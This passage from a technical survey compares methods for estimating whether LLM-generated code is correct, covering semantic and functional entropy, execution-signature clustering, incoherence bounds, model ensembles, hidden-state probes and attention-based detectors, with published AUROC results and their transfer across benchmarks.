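On SQL, between 93% and 97% of the groups were consistent, but the judge put 42% to 45% of the correct queries outside the largest group of correct ones. The SQL check is much cruder because it compared only whether queries passed or failed. The SQL prompt is also stricter, since it requires the judge to reject a pair if any valid database would make the results differ, whereas the Python prompt allows differences on edge cases.

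Wrong splits can harm the ranking. If the judge separates correct loops from correct formulas, as in the fourth row of the table for the even-numbers task, a working program gets a lower confidence score and may rank below a broken one. Bouchard and colleagues regard these splits as harmless for ranking because they make the detector too cautious and the AUROC stays high. But a high AUROC shows only that the method ranks programs well despite these mistakes, and a better judge might still raise it.

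The limited evidence on other judges is mixed. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a smaller model, gave AUROCs within 0.02 of the original judge's. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AUROCs fell by up to 0.07, and fell most on SQL.

Most of the signal in functional entropy must come from disagreement between the samples, rather than from a stronger judge indirectly checking a weaker model's answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 when Gemini-2.5-Flash was the judge, even though Gemini-2.5-Flash solves 87% of the Python problems and GPT-4o-mini only 51%. The judge is also not told what the task was.

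### Is this still the same method?

Semantic entropy with DeBERTa does not meet the definition of method transfer given at the start. A user who computes it on Python programs exactly as on trivia answers will get confidence scores close to 1 for nearly everything, with no sign in the output that anything is wrong. Counting the groups DeBERTa forms on a few dozen problems would quickly reveal the failure.

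Functional entropy is harder to classify. It keeps the sampling, the greedy grouping and the entropy formula, and needs no labelled programs. But it replaces the test for whether two answers agree, which is where code differs most from ordinary language. Sharma and David also kept these steps, but grouped programs by symbolic execution, which works out a program's behaviour from its code, instead of using a judge.

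Farquhar and colleagues had already considered using either DeBERTa or a prompted language model as the judge for question answering, and settled on GPT-3.5. A detector that already works this way may need little more than a new prompt to handle code. It seems fair to say that the framework transfers to code, though someone has to know that it needs adapting.

Bouchard and colleagues changed both the model and the question it answers, so their experiments don't show whether both changes were needed. They didn't report results for Gemini-2.5-Flash with the old question about entailment. Gemini might interpret "entails" sensibly when the answers are programs, in which case DeBERTa was the whole problem. Or it might group programs that describe the same task, in which case the wording of the prompt matters as much as the model. Running both prompts on the same samples would show which is true.

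## Comparing several programs by running them

A judge that reads two programs can only estimate whether they do the same thing, but running both on the same inputs shows whether they do so for those inputs. The detector samples several programs for one task, runs each on a fixed list of inputs and records the results. The list of results is the program's execution signature, and programs with identical signatures form a group.

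For n = 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7, `loop` and `closed_form` both have the signature (0, 0, 6, 12, 12). `short_range` has (0, 0, 6, 6, 12) and `first_n` has (0, 2, 30, 42, 56). If a program crashes on an input, the error type replaces the output.

Comparing signatures doesn't require knowing that 12 is the right answer for n = 6. This is an advantage over the self-written tests in *Code Is More Than Text*, where the model also writes the expected outputs and may get them wrong. However, the signatures don't show which group of programs is correct.

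### The inputs decide the groups

In the previous section's example, 11 programs for the even-numbers task fell into groups of 6, 3 and 2, with a confidence of 0.585. The five inputs above produce the same groups, but only because one of them is a positive even number. If the detector runs the programs only on odd values of n, `short_range` always returns the same output as `loop`. The groups of 6 and 3 merge into one group of 9, and the confidence rises to 0.80 although the programs haven't changed.

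Random inputs make this accident unlikely. Ten of them miss the difference about once in a thousand tries. But if two programs differ on only one input in a hundred, ten random inputs miss the difference 90% of the time.

Inputs outside the task's range cause the opposite mistake. For example, a detector that runs the programs on n = −4 treats `loop` and `closed_form` as different, although both are correct for every n the task allows.

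Researchers often start from the inputs in the benchmark's tests and change them at random, which is called fuzzing. A user who has no tests can't do this. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) therefore also tests a version that infers each argument's type from the function's interface and the prompt, then draws random values of that type. With this version, the AUROC of the paper's best-known score for programs from GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.75 to 0.71 on MBPP, and from 0.76 to 0.70 on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. The published results for execution-based detectors are thus probably a little better than a user without tests can expect.

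### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution removes the need to choose inputs. A tool runs the program with a symbol in place of n and records the expression the program computes and the conditions that lead to each branch. For `closed_form` the expression is (n//2)(n//2 + 1), and for `first_n` it is n(n + 1). A solver then looks for a value of n for which the two differ, such as n = 1, which gives 0 and 2.

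Loops are harder, because `loop` repeats its body a different number of times for each n and the tool can follow only a limited number of cases. Sharma and David give the tool ten seconds for each pair of programs and put both in the same group if it finds no counterexample in that time. A wrong program can therefore be grouped with correct ones when the difference is hard to find, as can also happen when the inputs are poorly chosen.

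They sampled five programs per problem from GPT-3.5 and CodeGen for LiveCodeBench. Instead of AUROC, they report the correlation between the uncertainty score and the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. A useful uncertainty score has a clearly negative correlation. These are the results for the 239 easy problems:

| Score | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, grouping made for question answering | −0.04 | −0.06 |
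| Semantic entropy, symbolic grouping, token probabilities | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Semantic entropy, symbolic grouping, equal probabilities | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information, grouping made for question answering | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Mutual information, symbolic grouping | −0.22 | −0.17 |

Semantic entropy goes from giving no signal to giving a moderate one with the new grouping. Bouchard and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced DeBERTa with a judge of functional equivalence.

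Mutual information comes from another method for question answering. The detector asks the model for an answer, adds that answer to the prompt and asks again. If the model knows the answer, its first reply should hardly affect the second. If it is unsure, it may be swayed by what it has just read. Mutual information measures this dependence by comparing how often two groups occur together with how often they would if the replies were independent:

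$$I = \sum_{i,t} \mu(i,t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(i,t)}{\mu^{\otimes}(i,t)}$$

Here $\mu(i,t)$ is the probability that the first program is in group $i$ and the second is in group $t$, and $\mu^{\otimes}(i,t)$ is what that probability would be if the two were independent. The method is meant to ignore variation that arises because a question has several good answers. Sharma and David suggest that it did worse than entropy because their programming problems are unambiguous, which leaves little of that variation to ignore. They didn't test this explanation on ambiguous tasks, although MBPP contains many.

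Using token probabilities instead of giving each of the five programs a probability of 1/5 helped slightly for GPT-3.5 and hurt slightly for CodeGen. The model's probability for its top-ranked program had a correlation with correctness of only 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for CodeGen.

One of their examples suggests why the probabilities can do harm. Three wrong CodeGen programs for the passenger-counting task behave differently, so they form three groups, with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The entropy formula from the previous section gives 0.005, close to complete certainty. Sharma and David get a high value, about 7.4, only because their formula adds the logarithms without weighting each by its group's probability. With equal probabilities, the entropy formula gives 1.10, the largest value possible for three programs.

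### Incoherence and its bound

Scores based on agreement usually come with no guarantee. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove one for code. They define the incoherence of a model on a task as the chance that two programs, sampled independently, give different outputs on a random input. The error is the chance that one sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input:

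$$I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big), \qquad E = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big)$$

$\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are the two programs, $X$ is the input and $f^*$ is the correct function. The proof assumes that each input has one right output:

1. If the two programs give different outputs on an input, they can't both be right, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. The chance of a disagreement is therefore no larger than the chance that the first program is wrong or the second is.
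3. That chance is at most the sum of the two separate chances, and each of these is $E$.

So $I \le 2E$, and the error is at least half the incoherence. A user can estimate $I$ without knowing any right answers.

For the 11 programs and five inputs above, `short_range` disagrees with the correct programs on one input, and `first_n` disagrees with both `short_range` and the correct programs on four. Drawing two of the 11 at random, with repeats allowed, gives an incoherence of 36/121, or 0.30. The error must therefore be at least 0.15, and it is 0.20. The error is an average over inputs, and it is lower than the share of wrong programs, 5/11, because even `first_n` gets n = 0 right.

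High incoherence proves that some programs are wrong, but the error rate can be anything when incoherence is zero. Valentin and colleagues also show how many trials are needed to detect disagreement. If 299 trials, each with two new programs and a new input, produce no disagreement, the incoherence is below 1% with 95% confidence. They describe this as a way to certify that a model writes correct programs for a task, but it shows only that the programs agree.

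### Two thirds of the errors

Valentin and colleagues tested incoherence on HumanEval and the cleaned-up version of MBPP, with 16 models ranging from Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a fuzzer produced 1,000 inputs from those in the benchmark's tests. Among tasks with some error, incoherence was above zero for 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, averaged over the models.

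These are shares of tasks, although the paper's abstract refers to incorrect programs. The standard is strict, since a task counts as having an error if the programs differ from the reference solution on any input tried. GPT-4o's detection rate on HumanEval, 0.7042, matches 50 tasks out of 71, so 71 of the benchmark's 164 tasks (43%) had some error. Yet GPT-4o's programs differed from the reference on only 9% of inputs on average. Many of the errors must appear on few inputs, and some may involve inputs that the task description doesn't cover.

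The proof guarantees that the method never flags a task on which every program matches the reference, so in this sense it has no false positives. But like functional entropy, incoherence gives the whole task one score, so in the even-numbers example it also flags the 6 correct programs. The guarantee fails on tasks with several correct outputs, because two correct programs can then disagree.

For GPT-4o, the number of programs and the variety among them mattered more than the number of inputs:

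| Change | Detection on MBPP | Detection on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs instead of 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 programs, 1,000 inputs | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 50 programs instead of 10 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Sampling temperature 0.2 instead of 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Sampling temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A higher temperature makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, so its mistakes are more likely to differ. Raising the temperature costs almost nothing, whereas using 50 programs instead of 10 increased the cost for MBPP from $9 to $44. Running the programs on 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised detection only from 0.68 to 0.74 on MBPP and from 0.66 to 0.72 on HumanEval.

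### The size of the largest group

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, uses a simpler score. A language model writes the inputs, the detector groups the programs by execution signature, and the confidence is the share of programs in the largest group. For the even-numbers task this is 6/11, or 0.55. The user gets a program from that group, or none if the confidence is too low.

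A variant in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) scores each program by the share of samples in its group. The correct programs again score 0.55, while those like `short_range` score 0.27 and those like `first_n` score 0.18. This score is nearly the same as the functional equivalence rate, but it compares programs by running them instead of using the judge.

Both scores assume that correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Ravuri proves that the estimate quickly becomes reliable as the number of samples grows, because a small group is very unlikely to look like a large one by chance. The proof concerns only the size of the group. Drawing more samples cannot show whether a large group is correct, because that depends on how the model makes mistakes.

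The thesis tests the method on LiveCodeBench with 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku per task. On 219 tasks, a randomly chosen program was correct 34% of the time, while a program from the largest group was correct 49% of the time. So grouping the programs can improve the answer as well as score it. The thesis compares the method with unfiltered output from several models, but not with other detectors.

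Ravuri concludes that the mistakes the method misses come from misread prompts, but his error analysis also lists tasks on which the largest group used an unsuitable algorithm. The strictest threshold did better than unfiltered output only after he removed both kinds of task. Since he removed them after seeing which tasks had failed, the improved figures don't indicate what a user would get.

He also criticizes symbolic grouping, saying it would separate two programs with the same outputs if one used a loop and the other recursion. That doesn't fit the procedure Sharma and David describe, which keeps two programs together unless the tool finds an input on which they differ. The procedure seems more likely to make the opposite mistake and group programs that behave differently.

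### How far apart the programs are

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. It treats a program that disagrees with the others on one input in a thousand just like one that disagrees on all of them. He and colleagues weight each pair of groups by the distance between them:

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the average difference between the results of groups $i$ and $j$. The difference is 1 when two programs give different outputs, or when one gives an output and the other crashes. It is 0.8 for two different errors and 0.6 for two identical errors, unless the programs are in the same group.

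A second score, DSDE, measures how far the samples are from the program that the user would receive:

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\, d_{c,i}$$

where $c$ is the group of that program. With the five inputs above, DSDE is 0.20 for a correct program, 0.25 for one like `short_range` and 0.65 for one like `first_n`. It barely separates `short_range` from the correct programs, since they differ on only one of the inputs. The share of samples in the same group separates them more clearly, at 0.27 and 0.55. Grading the distance therefore has a cost when a single wrong output makes a program count as wrong.

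He and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem and ran them on only ten inputs. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs over four models on LiveCodeBench:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DSDE | 0.81–0.84 |
| SDE | 0.79–0.83 |
| HonestCoder, which compares text, syntax and data flow | 0.65–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy with a language model as judge | 0.61–0.69 |
| Incoherence, as computed by Valentin and colleagues' tool | 0.53–0.69 |

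The paper attributes its scores' lead over incoherence to their graded distance, because incoherence uses what the paper calls a binary comparison. But incoherence also averages over inputs. If no program crashes, SDE is exactly half the incoherence of the same programs on the same inputs (18/121 and 36/121 for the even-numbers task), so the two would rank every task identically and have the same AUROC. The gap in the table must come from something else, such as the treatment of crashes, the choice of inputs or how the researchers ran the other tool.

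The HonestCoder baseline also looks doubtful, because its AUROC and both its correlations are identical for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, although one model solves 31% of the problems and the other 49%. The results for SDE and DSDE are therefore better evidence that these scores work than that they outperform the baselines.

The previous section left open whether a good judge would have been enough without a new prompt. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues measured 0.61 for semantic entropy, using a language model as judge and the method as designed for ordinary language. Bouchard and colleagues got 0.86 for the same model and benchmark by asking their judge about functional equivalence. The studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that what the judge is asked matters a good deal.

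It also means that running the programs is not clearly better than asking a judge the right question, since DSDE scored 0.84 for that model. DSDE took less time, though, at about 6 seconds per task compared with 13 for semantic entropy, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.78 with three programs and three inputs.

Both scores had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini on MBPP. *Look Before You Leap* reported 0.58 and 0.61 for token-probability scores on the same model and benchmark, so execution appears to help most where token-probability scores fail. The weakest result, 0.67, came from BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many libraries and often have several valid outputs. Requiring identical outputs was too strict there, so the researchers had to group programs by whether they met conditions in the task description.

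### When every program makes the same mistake

Suppose a share $e$ of a model's programs is wrong, and the wrong ones all give the same wrong output as each other on every input. The incoherence is then $2e(1-e)$, which is zero when all the programs are wrong and 0.18 when either a tenth or nine tenths are. Entropy has the same symmetry, and the largest group contains 0.9 of the programs at both of those error rates.

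How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The extended version of the incoherence paper, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), has results for each of the 16 models, including these:

| Model | Detection on MBPP | Detection on HumanEval | HumanEval error, all tasks | HumanEval error, tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 21.4% | 2.6% |
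| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.70 | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.48 | 0.30 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.28 | 6.1% | 5.3% |

Agreement between ten programs is good evidence that they are correct for Llama 3.1 8B, but almost none for Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, where the error rate is nearly the same with or without agreement. Better models don't always have this problem, since DeepSeek R1 has an error rate similar to the Claude models' but a much higher detection rate. A higher temperature might make the Claude programs more varied, but Valentin and colleagues varied the temperature only for GPT-4o.

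The same consistency can distort comparisons between models, because a model that repeats its mistakes looks better than it is. The 16 models ranked in nearly the same order by the share of tasks with disagreement as by the share with errors, with correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. But on MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had a higher average error than DeepSeek R1, even though its average incoherence was just over half as large.

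One remedy is to sample from several models, which may make different mistakes. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* examined easy LiveCodeBench problems on which at least three of six programs were wrong. When all six programs came from one model, at least five had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, this happened on 6%.

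The paper's score, ensemble semantic entropy, is the entropy of the models' averaged group probabilities. It equals the average of the models' individual entropies plus a term for the disagreement between models. If all of Qwen's programs fall in one wrong group and all of GLM's fall in another, each model has an entropy of zero, but the ensemble has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. On LiveCodeBench, the paper reports that the score correlates more strongly with correctness than single-model semantic entropy does. It also reports a 53.4% improvement in prediction accuracy when users accept programs under a strict limit on false positives.

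The ensemble score would also be 0.69 if Qwen's programs were all correct and only GLM's were wrong. Adding a weak model can therefore raise the score on problems that the stronger one has solved, so the second model should be good enough that its disagreement is evidence that the stronger model is wrong.

Using several models does not remove all shared errors either, as the remaining 6% shows. Ravuri's pool of programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku is another example. If only one of the models made a given mistake, the wrong group would contain at most half of the 100 programs. But he had to set the threshold at 0.57 to exclude every wrong answer, so the two models apparently sometimes made the same mistake.

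An unclear task description can lead different models to make the same mistake. On HumanEval, where Ravuri used only GPT-4o, wrong programs received high confidence on four tasks. One task is to sort a list of integers by the sum of their digits, but the description doesn't explain how to handle minus signs. The tests treat the first digit of a negative number as negative and the rest as positive, which few programmers would guess. Ravuri added a clarifying sentence to each description, and GPT-4o then solved all four tasks with high confidence.

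## Training a probe on the model's hidden states

Comparing samples can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A probe learns from labelled examples which hidden states tend to accompany wrong programs, so it might flag a program like `first_n` even if the model writes it on every attempt.

### Building a probe

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each hidden state consists of 2,560 numbers. A 200-token program therefore has 7,200 hidden states, and most probes use only one of them or an average. The usual procedure has five steps:

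1. Have the model write programs for a set of problems, and label each program by running its tests.
2. Choose a token position. Common choices are the last token of the prompt, the last token of the program, and an average over the whole program. Another option is to put the finished program into a new prompt that asks whether it is correct, and take the state at the end of that prompt.
3. Split the problems into training, validation and test sets.
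4. For each layer, fit a classifier to the hidden states of the training programs.
5. Keep the layer that does best on the validation set, and compute the AUROC on the test set.

The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A small neural network can capture more complicated patterns but has more parameters to fit. A simpler option is to average the hidden states of the correct programs, subtract the average for the wrong ones, and score a new program by how far its hidden state lies in the direction of the difference.

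The third step splits the data by problem rather than by program because researchers often sample several programs per problem. *CodeTD*, for example, uses 25 for each HumanEval problem. If one problem's programs were divided between the training and test sets, a probe could do well just by recognizing the problem and predicting the model's failure rate on it.

### Three methods from question answering

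SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, is a small neural network that takes a language model's hidden state and predicts whether a statement is true. Its design is not specific to facts, so someone with programs labelled as correct or incorrect can retrain it for code directly.

Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers to a question had high or low semantic entropy, so nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. Once trained, a probe estimates the entropy from a hidden state without drawing more samples. On code, the labels would be nearly useless if they came from DeBERTa, which puts almost all programs for a task in one group. Labels based on functional entropy or execution signatures should work better. But the probe would still learn to predict disagreement between samples, so, like sampling methods, it would be weak at detecting mistakes that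 the model always repeats.

EigenScore involves no training. It samples several outputs for one prompt and measures how widely their hidden states spread. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied it to code. They take the last layer's state at the last token of each of $m$ programs and compute

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I)$$

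where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states and $\alpha I$ is a small correction that keeps the determinant above zero. If the states are nearly identical, the determinant is tiny and the score is low. A high score means that the states vary a lot, which the method treats as a warning.

The score worked poorly when the researchers used it to predict whether at least half of a model's programs for a problem would pass. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC was 0.50 on LiveCodeBench and 0.66 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the values were 0.66 and 0.52. Asking the model whether each program was correct and averaging the probability of "Yes" gave AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.88 on the same problems. One possible reason for the score's poor results is that correct programs for a task can look very different, and the hidden state at the end of a program may depend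 on how it is written as well as on what it does.

### Predicting failure before any code exists

Bui and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on hidden states from finished programs. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, instead used Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The model solved 40% of the 444 LiveCodeBench problems in the dataset on its first attempt.

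Each training set had about 355 problems, far fewer than the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state, so a logistic regression with one weight per number could easily fit the training labels by chance. To reduce this risk, Di Cicco first compressed the states to the combinations of these numbers that account for 95% of their variation. He repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits, each time choosing the layer using only the training problems.

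The average AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length might explain part of this, since long problem descriptions often belong to hard problems. Di Cicco therefore removed the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state:

$$h'_j = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and a regression on the training set gives $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. A probe trained on the adjusted states reached 0.842. A logistic regression on length alone reached 0.657, and a more flexible model of length did no better.

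So the probe captures more than prompt length, but it runs before the program is written, so it can't capture anything about that particular program. It estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem. LiveCodeBench labels its problems as easy, medium or hard, and an AUROC for those labels alone would have been a useful baseline. The study also covers only one small model. Its margin of error of 0.008 describes how much the average varies over random splits of the same 444 problems. For a new set of that size, a margin of 0.03 to 0.04 is more realistic.

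A warning at this stage is still useful because it takes almost no computation. A user could send the problem to a stronger model or a person instead of generating code that will probably fail.

### Finished programs and single lines

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* compares probes that use the hidden state at a single token with more elaborate ones that select tokens or process a whole sequence of states. The single-token probes did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, and the elaborate ones brought no consistent gain. Users can therefore store one vector per program instead of hundreds. The result also suggests that the state at a well-chosen token contains most of the information these probes can use.

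To locate a mistake, however, a detector needs to score each part of the program. The thesis also ranks the lines of programs known to be wrong. In the best setting, the faulty line was among the top three 81% of the time. The task was much harder when correct programs were mixed in. Most HumanEval and MBPP solutions are only a few lines long, so three lines picked at random would often include the faulty one.

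Andriushchenko and colleagues built a detector that scores each line without knowing whether the program is wrong. It is a small Transformer, the same type of network as the language model itself, and works in four steps:

1. For each token, it combines the hidden states, attention weights and token probabilities into one vector.
2. It adds a code for the line that the token belongs to.
3. It passes the vectors through the Transformer, so that each one can take the surrounding code into account.
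4. It averages the results over the tokens in a line and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained and tested it on lines labelled with `diff`, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. These are averages over four models:

| Detector | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.256 |
| Best method without training, based on attention | 0.397 |
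| CodeBERT, a separate model that processes only the code | 0.472 |
| SAPLMA, refitted to code | 0.638 |
| Transformer with hidden states | 0.654 |
| Transformer with hidden states, attention and token probabilities | 0.678 |

Training a probe affects detection much more than the choice of architecture does. SAPLMA was designed for true and false statements, but it also transfers to code. It scores within 0.04 of the best detector, a gap smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.07 for each model.

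Andriushchenko and colleagues' detectors scored lower on the larger versions of DeepSeek-Coder, partly because those versions had a smaller share of faulty lines. A smaller share lowers this measure even for random scores, which got 0.31 on the smallest version and about 0.20 on the other two. The researchers suggest that larger models make subtler mistakes, but that could explain only the rest of the decline.

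A detector that works well on lines can work poorly on whole programs. The researchers also flagged a function as wrong if any of its lines scored above 0.5. On a test set of 205 functions, about half of them wrong, this rule missed 36 wrong functions and flagged 46 correct ones, so only 60% of its decisions were right. The paper notes that 0.5 may not be the best threshold. Using the highest line score also tends to flag longer programs, as using the minimum token probability does.

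Some detectors use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a code model such as CodeBERT to recognize hallucinated programs, then use its hidden states to reconstruct parts of the syntax tree. They reason that the parts they can recover influenced the model's decision, and they rank the matching lines as suspicious. The top-ranked line was faulty 43% of the time. Such a detector works on code from a closed commercial model, but it cannot use any uncertainty inside the model that wrote the program.

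### CodeTD and the shape of attention

Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of these weights in parallel. *CodeTD* is based on the idea that a model is more likely to make mistakes when the code it writes has lost its connection to the prompt.

The method turns each head's attention weights into a graph. Every token is a point, and the edge between tokens $i$ and $j$ has the weight $1-a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention between them, so strong attention gives a low weight. To measure how closely the code is tied to the prompt, the method treats all prompt tokens as one connected piece and adds the remaining edges in order of weight, lowest first. $\text{MTD}_0$ is the sum of the weights of the edges that joined two separate pieces when they were added.

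Consider three code tokens with the following attention weights:

| Code token | Strongest attention to the prompt | Strongest attention to earlier code | Joins at weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | none | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The second token has little direct connection to the prompt but joins it through the first. $\text{MTD}_0$ is 1.2, or 0.4 per code token. If 0.9 of the third token's attention went to the prompt, it would join at a distance of 0.1, and the average would drop to 0.2.

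A high value in this formula means a weak connection. The paper says this too, but elsewhere it associates a low value with code that has become detached from the prompt. The contradiction doesn't affect the results, because the detector learns from labelled programs which values suggest incorrect code.

For every head, *CodeTD* computes this average and a second one with the roles of prompt and code reversed. It also computes two similar measures based on loops in the graph, and the average attention from tokens to themselves in the prompt and in the code. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then uses all these numbers to predict whether the program is wrong. Keeping only the most useful 5% of the numbers hardly changed the results on MBPP.

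On programs from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, *CodeTD* reached an AUROC of 0.86 on HumanEval and 0.81 on MBPP. The average log-probability of the tokens, which needs no training, mostly scored between 0.60 and 0.70. *CodeTD*'s result on MBPP is much better than token-probability scores have achieved there in any of the studies so far.

LapEigvals, another trained detector that uses attention weights, usually scored only 2 to 5 points out of 100 below the topological detector. Training any detector on a model's attention seems to account for most of the improvement, and the topological measures of connection to the prompt add a little more.

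*CodeTD* can also use the attention of a model other than the one that wrote the program. For most of the models tested, running their code through Magicoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, gave the best results. This might extend the method to closed models, although training the detector would still require labelled code from them.

### Trained on one benchmark, tested on another

All the scores above come from detectors trained and tested on the same kind of problem. *CodeTD* also reports what happens when the detector comes from the other benchmark. These are seven of the ten comparisons:

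| Tested on | Model | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on the other benchmark | Average log-probability, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.691 |
| HumanEval | StarCoder2-7B | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.718 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.816 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| HumanEval | Magicoder-6.7B | 0.793 | 0.569 | 0.698 |
| MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.812 | 0.699 | 0.627 |
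| MBPP | StarCoder2-7B | 0.814 | 0.677 | 0.638 |
| MBPP | CodeLlama-7B | 0.834 | 0.695 | 0.577 |

The detector's score drops by between 0.11 and 0.22. On MBPP, it still beats the average log-probability for all five models, including the two missing from the table, for which it scores 0.709 and 0.735. On HumanEval, it does so for only three. The best result there is 0.803, for CodeLlama, but averaged over the five models, the detector trained on MBPP scores 0.683, almost the same as the average log-probability (0.681), which requires no labels.

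*CodeTD* suggests that the loss comes from the prompts, because the MBPP prompts included a worked example and the HumanEval prompts didn't. This is plausible because the method measures connections to the prompt. If so, a change in how a user writes prompts could make the detector perform worse even if the programming tasks stayed the same.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested simple directions in the hidden states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their test is to pick the one correct program out of four for the same task, so guessing gives 25%. These are the averages for directions that they computed by subtracting the mean for wrong programs from the mean for correct ones:

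| Direction fitted on | Correct choice on HumanEval | Correct choice on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 53% | 57% |
| MBPP+ | 44% | 35% |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 43% | 22% |

The probe's score drops 9 points from MBPP+ to HumanEval and 22 points from MBPP+ to the library-heavy tasks of BigCodeBench. The synthetic tasks did not improve the score on BigCodeBench.

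These averages include many poor choices of token and prompt. When the prompt contains only the task and the program, and the direction uses the last token, the transferred direction can be as good as the local one. On HumanEval, it picked the right program 79% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder and 71% for OpenCoder, compared with 75% and 65% for directions fitted on HumanEval. It did worse for Mistral, at 55% compared with 65%. The local directions were at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted them on only a tenth of HumanEval, or about 16 problems. For someone with very few labelled programs, a larger collection of similar exercises may be the better training set.

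But the good results depend on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Coder, adding a request to consider "the amount of correctness" when scoring the programs cut the 79% to 34%. Ribeiro and colleagues found no combination of prompt and token position that worked best everywhere, and recommend choosing both on labelled data from the new setting. However, a user with such data could also refit the probe on it.

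Campos and colleagues tested larger changes with newer models. They moved logistic regressions between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same LiveCodeBench problems. The probes use the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks whether a program is correct. The untrained alternative is the probability of "Yes" in answer to that prompt, which is essentially P(True). In the table, "home" means that the probe comes from the benchmark or language of the test, and "moved" means that it comes from another:

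| Score | LiveCodeBench, home | LiveCodeBench, moved | BigCodeBench, home | BigCodeBench, moved | Language, home | Language, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder, "Yes" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss, "Yes" | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

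The paper concludes that predictors of program correctness transfer between benchmarks, and all the transferred probes score above 0.5. But when the probe is tested on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on, it beats the untrained score in only one of four cases, by less than 0.01. When it is tested on a different language, its lead over the untrained score is 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which isn't statistically significant, and almost zero for gpt-oss.

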